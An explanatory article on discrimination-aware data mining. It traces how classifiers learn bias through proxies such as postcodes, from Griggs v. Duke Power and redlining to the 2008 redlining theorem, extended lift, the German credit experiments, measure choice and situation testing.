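# Discrimination-aware data mining: how classifiers learn bias from correlated features, and the methods built to prevent it

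## Background: discrimination, classifiers and what was believed before 2008

Discrimination-aware data mining is the area of computer science concerned with how decisions learned from past records come to disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. Data mining means searching large sets of records for patterns. The field takes its name from *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), in which Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed that deleting race or sex from the records is not enough to prevent discrimination when other information points to the same people. Most of the ideas they needed were older and came from civil rights law, economics and credit scoring.

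### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a procedure that puts each case into one of a few classes, for instance a loan application into "grant" or "refuse". A person can write one by hand, but more often a computer derives it from past records.

Suppose a bank has files on 1,000 past borrowers. Each file lists the borrower's income, years in the job, existing debts and postcode at the time of application. These facts are the features. Each file also records whether the borrower repaid, which is the label, the outcome the bank wants to predict. Training is the search for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few mistakes as possible. A learning algorithm might start with a scorecard that awards points for income and job tenure, compare its predictions with what the 1,000 borrowers did, and adjust the points until no adjustment reduces the errors further. The bank then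 uses the finished scorecard on new applicants, whose labels are not yet known. The algorithm can use any feature that reduces errors, regardless of why it does, so if borrowers from one postcode repaid less often, the postcode affects the score just as income does.

A base rate is the share of a group that actually has a given outcome. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 borrowers are in group A and 400 are in group B, and that 540 borrowers in group A and 320 in group B repaid. The base rate of repayment is then 90% in group A and 80% in group B. Knowing these group rates is not enough to tell which 320 borrowers in group B repaid.

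The bank could also have used loan officers' approval decisions as the training label. A classifier trained on this label predicts the officers' decisions rather than the borrowers' behavior. If the officers turned away sound applicants from one group, the classifier learns those refusals as correct answers. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give the example of employers who keep pregnant women out of certain jobs. These employers' records will show a strong association between pregnancy and refusal. A classifier trained on the records may well learn this discriminatory practice as a general rule, possibly so deep inside the model that its users never notice.

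### Protected attributes and the two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Researchers in this field write it as S in formulas. US federal statutes on credit, housing and employment cover race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, marital status, age and pregnancy, though not every statute covers all of them. The protected group is the set of people whose value of S puts them at risk of worse treatment. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city.

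Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The rough US equivalents are "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact"; the latter goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. When it ended that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma from any worker who wanted to leave the Labor Department. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment title of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company added two aptitude tests for new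 employees who wanted to work in any other department. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests alone would have excluded about half of all graduates.

None of these requirements mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The diploma was a proxy in the sense just defined. In a pool with equal numbers of white and Black men, 34 out of every 46 diploma holders, or 74%, would be white.

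The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not matter. The Act also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and the employer had to show that a requirement was really related to the job. Duke Power could not show this, because white employees hired without diplomas before the rule had continued to do the work well and win promotions. But the justices also wrote that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their minority origins. Unequal pass rates therefore did not decide a case by themselves, but they did oblige the employer to justify the requirement. Lawyers in the United States and Europe still argue about how far that obligation extends.

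### Redlining

The best-known proxy is the address. Redlining is the practice of denying loans or insurance to whole neighbourhoods, usually ones where a minority lives. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, the practice predated the US government's involvement, but the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, made it an institution. The FHA redlined from its first year, 1934. Its staff had concluded that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might later live, since property values might fall over the 15 to 20 years of the mortgage. *Redlining* also notes that the agency's 1938 underwriting manual warned of "inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants restricting who could occupy a house.

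The evidence for tracing redlining to the Home Owners' Loan Corporation's maps is weaker than popular accounts often suggest. Between 1935 and 1940 the corporation graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities by lending risk, from green for the best to red for the worst, as the FRED Blog's *Residential segregation and redlining* describes. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* shows that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) was already excluding the neighbourhoods where most urban Black Americans lived before the maps existed, and that its pattern hardly changed afterwards. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation itself lent widely in those neighbourhoods. In many cities the FHA judged neighbourhoods on block-level data from relief programmes and the Census, which makes its method more like a modern scoring model than a colour-coded map is.

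A lender that refuses loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods can discriminate by race without asking any applicant's race. Some white applicants who live there are refused, and some Black applicants who live elsewhere are not, but the refusals mostly affect Black applicants. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned this practice, known as redlining, when it was racially motivated.

### Dislike and group averages

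Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination by motive. Gary Becker analysed the first, now called taste-based discrimination, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). An employer or lender who discriminates in this way dislikes a group and is willing to lose money to avoid it. An employer who refuses good Black workers leaves them to competitors, so Becker concluded that this kind of discrimination is unprofitable in a sufficiently competitive market.

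In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker who lacks facts about a person uses the average of the person's group instead, and need not dislike the group. If the bank in the earlier example makes money only on applicants with at least an 85% chance of repaying, and knows only their group, it accepts everyone in group A, where 90% repay, and refuses everyone in group B, where 80% would. It therefore turns away 320 people who would have repaid and accepts 60 who will not. Competition offers no obvious remedy because, as Ruggieri and colleagues report, field experiments indicate that the practice can be profitable even though it is illegal.

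Decisions based on group averages can also discriminate through a proxy. Ruggieri and colleagues examined 827 loans for which a bank had recorded repayment, and picked out clients from districts with high crime and unemployment whose loans ran for 31 to 42 months. About 6% of these clients had trouble repaying, but the figure was 25% among those who lived in a region with only one or two cities, so the bank might be tempted to refuse such people in future. Everyone in this smaller group was over 56, and they made up 80% of the older clients in the larger set, so refusing them because of their region would in effect have discriminated by age. The example rests on very few people. No pattern this strong survived when the researchers required a rule to cover at least 1% of the loans, or about eight clients. It is therefore better taken as an illustration of the mechanism than as a finding about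 older borrowers.

The distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination applies imperfectly to classifiers. A classifier has no tastes, but one trained on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers will reproduce their prejudice. Training on repayment instead avoids this problem but leaves statistical discrimination in place, because the prediction for each person is always more or less an average over people with similar features.

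### What people expected of automated scoring

Before 2008, the main argument for automated scoring was consistency. Two loan officers may judge the same file differently, and one officer may judge it differently on different days, but a scorecard gives identical files the same score. Even Ruggieri and colleagues, who studied the danger of such models, accepted that the models could make decisions less arbitrary.

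The usual safeguard against discrimination was to leave out the protected attribute, since a model that never receives an applicant's race cannot treat two applicants differently because of it. Lenders typically did not have their applicants' race on file anyway, and in some settings could not lawfully collect it. Leaving out the attribute prevents direct discrimination, but a model can still discriminate indirectly through a correlated feature such as postcode.

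In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applicants. The school rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening strongly affected who got in. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules that imitated them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that he kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90 to 95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

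Like a modern classifier, Franglen's program had features (from the application form), labels (the panel's past gradings) and a measure of success (agreement with those labels). It was not machine learning in the present sense, because Franglen wrote the rules by hand.

The form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and penalised the second group. Lower scores were better. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked an administrator who was running the program to enter one application in two versions. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) reports that the candidate scored 19 as a Caucasian man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-Caucasian woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap matches the combined penalties reported by IEEE Spectrum,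 which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the UK's Race Relations Act. In 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

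Administrators had concluded from the 90 to 95% agreement that the program could replace the panel. But if the panel is biased, high agreement only means that the program copies its biased decisions well. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias beyond what already existed. When an internal review noticed that name and birthplace affected the score, Franglen defended the rules by assuring the committee that they came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

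The case is weaker evidence against leaving out the protected attribute than it first appears. Race was not on the form, but the program was written to infer it, and marking people down for an inferred race is direct discrimination. The program also used sex as an explicit input. Nobody had yet shown that a program with no instruction to infer race could produce the same result.

The inquiry did show that discrimination is harder to detect when race isn't recorded. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so by that comparison St George's looked like one of the better schools even though it had discriminated. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without the corresponding share among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the national application form had no question about race. The commission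 recommended adding one.

Among data miners the problem came up mostly in passing. Clifton (2002) included a slide on mortgage redlining in a conference tutorial, *Privacy, Security, and Data Mining*. Clifton recalled that banks had drawn lines around high-risk neighbourhoods, often minority ones, and then asked about data mining that "singles out" minorities. Ruggieri and colleagues credit the 2003 version of the tutorial with recognising that a classifier could discriminate by race in home loans. However, the techniques Clifton taught in 2002 were for keeping records and rules secret, and none of them would have helped a bank whose model had learned to pick out minority neighbourhoods on its own.

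## 2008: discriminatory rules and the redlining theorem

Clifton had warned that a bank's model might single out minority neighbourhoods, but had offered no way to detect this. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed a method in 2008 at KDD, a leading data mining conference. They treated discrimination as a pattern that a computer can find by searching a file of past decisions for situations in which a protected group did much worse than people in general. Their paper defines a discriminatory rule, proves a theorem that connects such rules with innocent-looking ones, and tries both on German credit records. In 2010 the same three researchers published a longer journal version with Ruggieri as first author. It adds a second theorem, a second dataset, a closer analysis of the German records and an account of how much computing the search takes.

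Ruggieri and colleagues give two reasons why an investigator needs this kind of search. First, discrimination can be limited to a small group within the data. A bank may treat women and men alike overall but still turn down almost every older woman who wants a car loan. Standard statistics can test for this, but only once somebody suspects it. Second, the records often lack the protected attribute, so an investigator looking for racial discrimination may have people's postcodes but not their race.

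### Rules, support and confidence

The vocabulary comes from association rule mining, a technique for finding which facts tend to occur together in a large file. An item is one fact about a record, such as "city = New York", and an itemset is a set of items that hold at the same time. The support of an itemset is the share of all records that contain it. An association rule X → Y connects two itemsets, and its confidence is the share of records with X that also have Y:

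conf(X → Y) = supp(X, Y) / supp(X)

When Y is a decision, such as a refusal, data miners call X → Y a classification rule. The rule's lift is its confidence divided by the share of all records that have Y.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 200 of them from tenants, and refuses 150, including 60 from tenants. The rule "tenant → refused" then has a support of 6% (60 of 1,000) and a confidence of 30% (60 of 200). The bank refuses 15% of all applications, so the lift is 30/15, or 2.

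The number of possible itemsets grows exponentially with the number of items. Mining programs therefore keep only itemsets whose support reaches a minimum set by the analyst. A low minimum lets the program find rules in smaller subsets of the data, but those rules are based on fewer people.

### Extended lift and α-protection

The analyst first lists the groups that may suffer discrimination. Ruggieri and colleagues call the descriptions of these groups potentially discriminatory itemsets. The list can include combinations, since an employer might hire women and older people but turn away older women. Any other itemset is potentially non-discriminatory. Both names include "potentially" because a rule about a protected group may be harmless and a rule about a postcode may be harmful.

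A potentially discriminatory rule has the form A, B → C. Here A is the protected group, C is the decision, and B is the context, the set of non-protected conditions within which the analyst compares the group with everyone. The extended lift of the rule is the group's rate divided by the rate for everyone in the context:

extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for New York. A lender gives a bad credit rating to 25% of all applicants in the city and to 75% of Black applicants, so the extended lift is 3. A rule is α-protective if its extended lift is below a threshold α, and α-discriminatory if it reaches α or exceeds it. At α = 3 the New York rule is discriminatory, though only just. (MPI-SWS's *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of course slides from a German research institute, defines a rule that lands exactly on α as protective.)

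Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them Black, and that a bad rating means refusal. It refuses 250 people, 150 of them Black. Black applicants are 20% of those who applied and 60% of those refused, and 60/20 is again 3. The two calculations always agree because both reduce to the same fraction of head counts, here (150 × 1,000) / (200 × 250). Ruggieri and colleagues use this to tie extended lift to discrimination law, where the question is often whether a group is over-represented among people denied a benefit.

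Extended lift can understate a gap, however, because it compares the protected group with everyone in the context, including the group itself. In the example, the lender refuses 12.5% of the other applicants and six times that share of Black applicants, but the extended lift is only 3. The measure also cannot exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the context. If women are half of the applicants, their extended lift is at most 2, even when every refusal goes to a woman. An analyst who sets α at 3 will therefore never flag a group that makes up more than a third of a context.

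Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination. Their method ranks rules by how unequal the outcomes are, but the analyst has to choose α and so decide how much inequality is too much. A high extended lift does not prove discrimination either, since the lender may have had a good reason for the difference that the context does not capture.

### Why yes-or-no decisions need a stricter test

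When there are only two possible outcomes, a small relative difference in the rate of one can mean a large relative difference in the rate of the other. In the German credit data, 96.3% of people who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account had a good credit rating. Among the divorced, separated or married women in this group, the figure was 84.6%. The extended lift for a good rating is 84.6/96.3, or 0.88, which looks like a modest disadvantage. The extended lift for a bad rating is 4.15, because 15.4% of these women had a bad rating, compared with 3.7% of the whole group.

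An analyst who examined only the rule about good ratings would have missed this. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore define strong α-protection, which requires the extended lifts for both outcomes to stay below α. If γ is the group's rate for one outcome and δ is the rate for everyone in the context, the two lifts are

γ / δ and (1 − γ) / (1 − δ)

and the strong test uses whichever is larger.

The stricter test also finds rules that a search would otherwise miss. This example has only 13 women, 11 with good ratings and two with bad ones. Two people in 1,000 is well below a 1% minimum support, so the program never lists the rule about bad ratings. It does list the rule about good ratings, and the analyst can use that to calculate the lift for bad ratings. This method found most of the strongly discriminatory rules in the German data.

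### The redlining theorem

The main result of the 2008 paper extends the method to records that omit the protected attribute. An analyst can combine a rule about an unprotected trait with outside information, such as census figures, to calculate a lower bound on how badly a protected group fared.

Consider only the people in some context B. Let C be refusal, let A be the protected group, and let D be an unprotected trait such as living in a certain neighbourhood. The records supply two numbers:

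- γ, the refusal rate among people with trait D
- δ, the refusal rate among everyone in the context

Outside information supplies two more:

- β1, the share of group A that has trait D
- β2, the share of people with trait D who belong to group A

The unknown is the refusal rate of group A.

Among the people with trait D, a share β2 belong to A, and the lender refused a share γ. If these two shares add up to more than 100%, some of the people refused must belong to A, and they make up at least β2 + γ − 1 of the people with D. Multiplying this share by the number of people with D gives the minimum number who belong to A and were refused.

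To turn that number into a rate for group A, divide it by the size of A. This requires the ratio of the size of D to the size of A. The number of people who are in both can be written as β1 times the size of A or as β2 times the size of D. These are equal, so the ratio is β1/β2. The result is

conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β1/β2)(β2 + γ − 1)

Dividing the right-hand side by δ gives a lower bound on the extended lift. When this bound is positive, it rises with both β1 and β2, so it remains valid if the analyst replaces their exact values with the lowest possible ones. Applying the same reasoning to the people the lender accepted gives an upper bound on the group's refusal rate, 1 − (β1/β2)(β2 − γ), which the strong test can use.

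### Counting people in neighbourhood 10451

Ruggieri and colleagues apply the theorem to a New York neighbourhood with the postcode 10451, again with invented figures. The lender refuses 95% of applicants from the neighbourhood and 25% of applicants citywide. Its records do not include race, but according to the census 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black.

Take 1,000 applicants from the neighbourhood, with the same racial mix as its residents. The lender refuses 950 and accepts 50, and 800 of the 1,000 are Black. The refusal rate for Black applicants is lowest if all 50 acceptances went to them:

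| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Other applicants | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The lender must therefore have refused at least 750 of the 800 Black applicants, or 93.75%, which is 3.75 times the city's refusal rate of 25%. The formula gives the same answer with γ = 0.95, β2 = 0.8 and β1 = 1. β1 is 1 because the protected group in this calculation is Black people who live in 10451, so every member lives there.

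A classifier trained on records without race could easily learn the rule "10451 → refuse", since it needs only the postcode. Anyone who applied the rule would impose at least this burden on the neighbourhood's Black residents, whatever they intended. This is why removing the protected attributes is, as Pedreschi and colleagues showed, "not enough". *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) later used the theorem to formally define redlining rules as rules that contain no protected item but, combined with background information, imply an α-discriminatory rule.

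The figure of 3.75 compares Black residents of the neighbourhood with the whole city, so it does not show that the lender treated them worse than their white neighbours. In the table, the lender refuses all the other applicants from the neighbourhood, so they do slightly worse than the Black applicants. The harm comes from refusing almost every applicant from a mostly Black neighbourhood, which makes it indirect discrimination.

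The calculation also doesn't establish anything about Black New Yorkers in general, most of whom live elsewhere. For them, β1 is the share who live in 10451. If that share were 10%, the theorem would guarantee only a refusal rate of at least 9.4%, which is well below the city's average, so the analyst could conclude nothing from it. The bound would exceed the average only if the share were above about 27%.

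### Why the analyst needs both shares

An example from the German credit data shows how β1 and β2 are used together. The context is people with a critical credit history, savings below 100 units, no checking account and at least 2.8 years at their current residence. Of these people, 2.7% had a bad credit rating, but among those aged 30 or under the figure was 16.7%. Suppose an analyst has no data on sex or marital status and wants to know whether this higher rate applied to women who were married, separated or divorced.

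If the young people and these women were exactly the same people, the women's extended lift would be 16.7/2.7, or about 6.2. Suppose instead that the analyst knows only that at least 95% of the young people in the context are women of this kind. That settles very little. It could still be that 99% of these women are over 30, in which case a rule about young people hardly touches them. The analyst also has to know what share of the women are young. If it is at least 70%, the theorem gives

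(0.7/0.95) × (0.95 + 0.167 − 1) = 0.086

or 8.6%, which is 3.19 times the rate in the context. Ruggieri and colleagues could check the result, because the German file does record sex and marital status. The true value was 3.37.

The bound was close in this case, but it depends heavily on β2. When the researchers lowered β1 by 5%, from 0.7 to 0.665, the bound fell in proportion, from 3.19 to 3.03. When they lowered β2 by a similar amount, from 0.95 to 0.9, the bound fell to 1.93, because the overlap term, β2 + γ − 1, dropped from 0.117 to 0.067. If β2 had been 0.83 or less, there would have been no guaranteed overlap and the theorem would have given no useful bound.

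The theorem is therefore more useful where refusal rates are high. If a lender refuses 95% of a neighbourhood, the analyst can draw a conclusion even when the protected group is a fairly small share of the population. If the lender refuses 20%, the group must make up more than 80% of the neighbourhood before the bound rises above zero. An uninformative bound does not rule out discrimination, since the group's true refusal rate may still be high.

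Later work indicates that the analyst could not simply replace the bound with a best guess. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that when the protected attribute is unrecorded, proxies generally do not determine the size of a disparity, so any single estimate is biased unless strong assumptions hold. In earlier studies of mortgage data, for instance, researchers who guessed applicants' race from proxies tended to overestimate the disparity. The 2008 theorem avoids this problem by giving a range, though the range is often wide.

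### When the rule concerns the favoured group

The redlining theorem cannot handle one very common kind of inference, such as using a rule about men to draw a conclusion about women. No man is a woman, so β2 is zero and the formula cannot be applied. But if men did better than average, women must have done worse. A second theorem, which Ruggieri and colleagues added in 2010, makes this inference exact for attributes with two values.

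Their example from the German data concerns single men who rent their home, have been employed for one to four years and want to buy a new car. In this context, 90% of all people had a good credit rating, as did 100% of those who were not foreign workers. Suppose the context contained 100 people, half of them foreign workers. Of the 90 good ratings, 50 belonged to the non-foreign workers and 40 to the foreign workers, so 20% of foreign workers had a bad rating, against 10% of everyone. The strong test gives 2.0, which is the true value in the data and the highest possible for a group that makes up half of the context.

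In general, if β is the protected group's share of the context, γ is the favoured group's rate for some outcome and δ is the rate for everyone, the protected group's rate is

δ/β + (1 − 1/β)γ

An analyst who knows β exactly therefore gets an exact answer. If the analyst knows only that β lies between 49.5% and 50.5%, the theorem gives a lower bound of 1.62. Most of that drop is avoidable, because the theorem uses 49.5% in one part of the formula and 50.5% in the other, although β has only one value. Using the same β throughout and taking the lowest result over the range raises the bound to 1.98.

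### The German credit experiment

The German credit dataset has 1,000 records of bank account holders, each with a good or bad credit rating, and it includes their savings, employment, housing, age and other details. Researchers later found errors in how it had been coded. Ruggieri and colleagues treated the ratings as decisions to grant or deny credit, and chose four protected items:

- being a woman who is divorced, separated or married
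- being over 52
- being unemployed, or unskilled and non-resident
- being a foreign worker

With a minimum support of 1%, the program found 1.45 million potentially discriminatory rules and 1.27 million rules without protected items. Extracting the rules and checking them for α-protection took less than a minute on an ordinary PC. Lowering the minimum to 0.3% raised the number of potentially discriminatory rules to 20 million. The counts of potentially discriminatory rules include every rule that contains a protected item, whatever its extended lift.

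The rules that Ruggieri and colleagues print as examples differ greatly in strength:

| Context | Protected group | Bad ratings in the group | Bad ratings in the context | Extended lift | Group members with bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known savings | Non-single women | 27% | 18% | 1.52 | 13 |
| Skilled, employed 1–4 years, owns real estate | Non-single women | 48% | 20% | 2.39 | 11 |
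| Employed 1–4 years, two existing credits | People over 52 | 100% | 28% | 3.60 | 5 |
| Wants to buy a used car | Non-single women over 52 | 100% | 17% | 6.06 | 3 |
| Employed 1–4 years, large savings | People over 52 | 100% | 11% | 9.00 | 2 |

The rules with the highest extended lift are based on the fewest people. The lift of 9 comes from a context of 18 people, only two of whom had bad ratings, and both happened to be over 52. The researchers picked some of these examples to show that lift rises as support falls, but the full set of rules follows the same pattern. A program that makes more than a million comparisons among 1,000 people will find some large differences by chance. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance. Without such tests, the rules at the bottom of the table are best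 read as suggestions about which files a human investigator should examine.

The choice of protected groups also affects the results, because the program searches every combination of the items it is given but cannot find a group the analyst left out. With the original four items, the rules with the highest extended lifts mostly concerned bad ratings. In one exception, among people who had been employed for less than a year, had no known property and had nobody backing the loan, non-single women were 2.14 times as likely as average to have a good rating. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a policy of helping disadvantaged groups, though only five women were involved. To look for favouritism, they then replaced the list with single men and people aged 42 to 52. Rules about bad ratings became much rarer and weaker, while rules about good ratings became slightly more common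 and stronger.

### How much the inference depends on background knowledge

To test the redlining theorem, Ruggieri and colleagues pretended that the German file contained none of the protected items. They mined rules from the remaining items and used the theorem to infer rules about the protected groups. Evidence of discrimination remained even without the protected items. With a minimum support of 0.3%, they could infer 390 rules that were strongly discriminatory at α = 4, meaning that the protected group received one of the two ratings at least four times as often as people in the same context overall.

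However, the test strongly favored the method. The theorem requires background information on how the protected groups overlap with other traits, and the researchers took it from the complete German file. They extracted every such association that met the minimum support, with its exact value, which gave them 2.1 million background rules at 1% support and 24.2 million at 0.3%. They acknowledge that a real investigator, working from statistics, surveys and expert knowledge, would have only thousands.

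The detail of the background rules mattered even more than their number. When Ruggieri and colleagues restricted the background rules to those with at most three conditions, the highest value the theorem could produce was 2.45, for two rules. A census table may give the racial mix of a postcode, or perhaps of each age group within it, but it is unlikely to give the share of married women among young people with a critical credit history, small savings and no checking account. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unprotected features can carry a great deal of information about protected groups, but much weaker evidence that a regulator without access to the protected attribute could find the discrimination.

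### Records of repayment

The German ratings stand for a bank's decisions, whereas the 827 loans that Ruggieri and colleagues took from a 1999 data mining contest record whether the client repaid without trouble. In the loan data, a high extended lift can therefore reveal a pattern that would tempt a bank to discriminate statistically in future. It cannot reveal past discrimination, because clients who fall behind on a loan are not discriminating against anyone.

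The protected groups in this dataset were women and people over 56. One rule covered clients in high-crime districts who had no credit card and whose loans ran for 31 to 42 months. Half of the older people among them had trouble repaying, about six times the rate for the whole group. Another rule covered older women in districts with particular levels of average pay and entrepreneurship, who had trouble repaying at 3.47 times the average rate for all clients there. Each rule had a support of 0.3%, or about three clients at most. Ruggieri and colleagues warn that a bank should not base lending rules on such patterns, because the rules would discriminate against older people and women.

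The bank would face the same danger if it deleted age and sex. In the earlier example, the clients from regions with one or two cities were all over 56. Ruggieri and colleagues state that the theorem gives a figure of 4.2 for older clients as a whole, but their numbers give 3.3. With β1 = 0.8 and β2 = 1, the guaranteed rate of trouble is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. Dividing that by the 6% rate for everyone in the context gives 3.3. Their 4.2 is 25/6, which is correct only for the older clients who live in those regions.

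The mistake does not affect the argument that region can stand in for age. But the case is harder to judge than refusals by a biased loan officer. If the pattern were real and lasting, a bank that used it would predict risk correctly while burdening older people. Extended lift measures the burden but cannot show whether the accuracy justifies it.

### The parallel with privacy attacks

Removing race from a file to make decisions fair is similar to removing names from medical records to make them anonymous. In privacy research, an attacker combines the anonymous file with outside information to work out who the patients are. An anti-discrimination authority that uses the redlining theorem does much the same, but it recovers information about groups and has a legitimate reason to do so. Ruggieri and colleagues pointed out this resemblance in 2010 and left open whether techniques from privacy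 research would help.

*Anti-discrimination Analysis Using Privacy Attack Strategies* (Ruggieri, 2014) took up the idea and adapted several attacks for use by such authorities. One relies on Fréchet bounds, the smallest and largest overlap that two groups can have when only their sizes are known. The redlining theorem uses a bound of this kind to get β2 + γ − 1. Other attacks helped with records that someone had already altered to protect privacy or hide discrimination. In experiments, the attacks could uncover hidden discriminatory practices.

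Defences against attackers can also help limit discrimination. One of them, t-closeness, applies to groups of records in a published table that look identical to an outsider. It requires the distribution of a sensitive attribute within each group to differ from that in the whole table by no more than t. Ruggieri (2014), in *Using t-closeness anonymity to control for non-discrimination*, proved that a table that meets this requirement is also α-protective, for a value of α that depends on t and on the chosen measure of discrimination. He then adapted two existing anonymisation methods to limit discrimination. One replaces exact values with broader categories, such as an age with an age range, which removes some of the detail a lender would use to predict repayment.

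## From 2009: which differences count as discrimination?

A bank shown a list of α-discriminatory rules could argue that the pattern was a coincidence, that the women were riskier borrowers than the men, that the women failed a requirement the bank was entitled to impose, or that sex did not cause the refusals. From 2009 onwards, researchers built tests for each of these defences.

### Three refusals out of three

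The rule about non-single women over 52 who wanted a used car has an extended lift of 6.06, but it is based on only three cases. All three had bad ratings, compared with 16.5% of cases in the context. In their 2009 paper on measuring discrimination, Pedreschi and colleagues treated such figures as estimates and used standard statistical methods to calculate confidence intervals for them.

Suppose the bank refuses women of this kind at a true rate q. The chance that it refuses three out of three is then q³. A 95% interval excludes any q low enough to put this chance below 2.5%, and q³ = 0.025 gives q = 0.29, so the interval runs from 29% to 100%. If the 16.5% is exact, the lowest lift consistent with the data is 29/16.5, or about 1.8, which is well below a threshold of α = 3.

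Taken alone, the rule still suggests that these women did worse than average. At a true rate of 16.5%, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.165³, or about 1 in 220. But nobody picked out these women in advance; the program found them while producing 20 million potentially discriminatory rules at a minimum support of 0.3%. A bank that treated everyone alike would, by chance, refuse all three people in about 90,000 of 20 million separate groups of three. Real rules overlap heavily, so this figure only indicates the scale of the problem.

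The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For an error rate of 5% and 20 million tests, a rule passes only if its pattern would arise by chance less than once in 400 million. In a context with a 16.5% refusal rate, the bank would have to refuse 11 women out of 11. The correction is stricter than necessary when rules overlap, but 1 in 220 is so far from 1 in 400 million that a milder one would hardly help. This is a problem for rule mining, whose main attraction was that it could find discrimination in small subsets of the data.

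### Different measures, different suspects

Extended lift compares a protected group with everyone in the context. Courts and legislatures more often compare it with the people outside the group, and they do so in different ways. Let p1 be the refusal rate in the protected group and p2 the rate among everyone else. In the invented New York example, the lender refused 75% of Black applicants and 12.5% of the others:

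| Measure | Formula | New York example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p1 − p2 | 62.5 points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p2 | 6 |
| Selection rate | (1 − p1) / (1 − p2) | 0.29 |
| Odds ratio | risk ratio / selection rate | 21 |

According to Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, UK law mentions the risk difference, the EU Court of Justice has put more emphasis on the risk ratio, and US courts mainly use the selection rate. The measures always agree on whether a group did worse, but they often disagree on which cases are the most serious. If one lender refuses 8% of women and 1% of men, the risk ratio is 8 and the selection rate is 0.93. If another refuses 60% of women and 30% of men, the risk ratio is only 2, but the selection rate is 0.57. An investigator would therefore start with the first lender when ranking cases by risk ratio,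 but with the second when ranking them by selection rate.

This matters because an investigator has time to examine only the top of the list. Pedreschi and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-ranked rules in the German credit data under each measure, with a minimum support of 2%. The risk-ratio and selection-rate lists overlapped less than any other pair. The selection-rate list left out a rule with a risk ratio of 7.8 but included one with a ratio of 1.24.

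The choice of comparison group mattered just as much. The rule with the highest risk ratio, 9.5, was not among the top 1,000 by extended lift. The protected group must have made up at least 79% of that rule's context, so the average for "everyone" was mostly the group's own. Requiring each rule to cover at least 20 people also lowered the highest extended lift to 1.81. Rules about two or three people had reached 6 and 9.

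### Comparing similar people

A significant difference can still mislead if the two groups contain different kinds of applicants. As MPI-SWS points out in its course slides, a defendant can object in court that a rule about women and hiring groups together people with very different skills. Adding conditions to the context makes the people in it more alike but leaves fewer of them.

Lawyers already had a method for this, called situation testing. An investigator sends out pairs of applicants who match in everything relevant except, say, race, and sees whether they get the same answer. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered such tests in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated minorities. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the idea in 2011 to records of past decisions, where the investigator can no longer send anyone. Their method looks in the file for people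 who could have served as the matching applicants:

1. Take a woman whom the bank refused.
2. Measure how far every other applicant is from her on the attributes the bank may lawfully consider. For numbers such as income, the distance is the difference in standard deviations. For categories such as housing type, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they do not.
3. Find the k women and the k men who are closest to her.
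4. Subtract the share of these men whom the bank refused from the share of these women whom it refused.
5. If the difference is at least t, a threshold chosen by the analyst, label the decision as discriminatory.

With k = 4, for example, the bank might have refused three of the four nearest women and one of the four nearest men, a difference of 50 percentage points.

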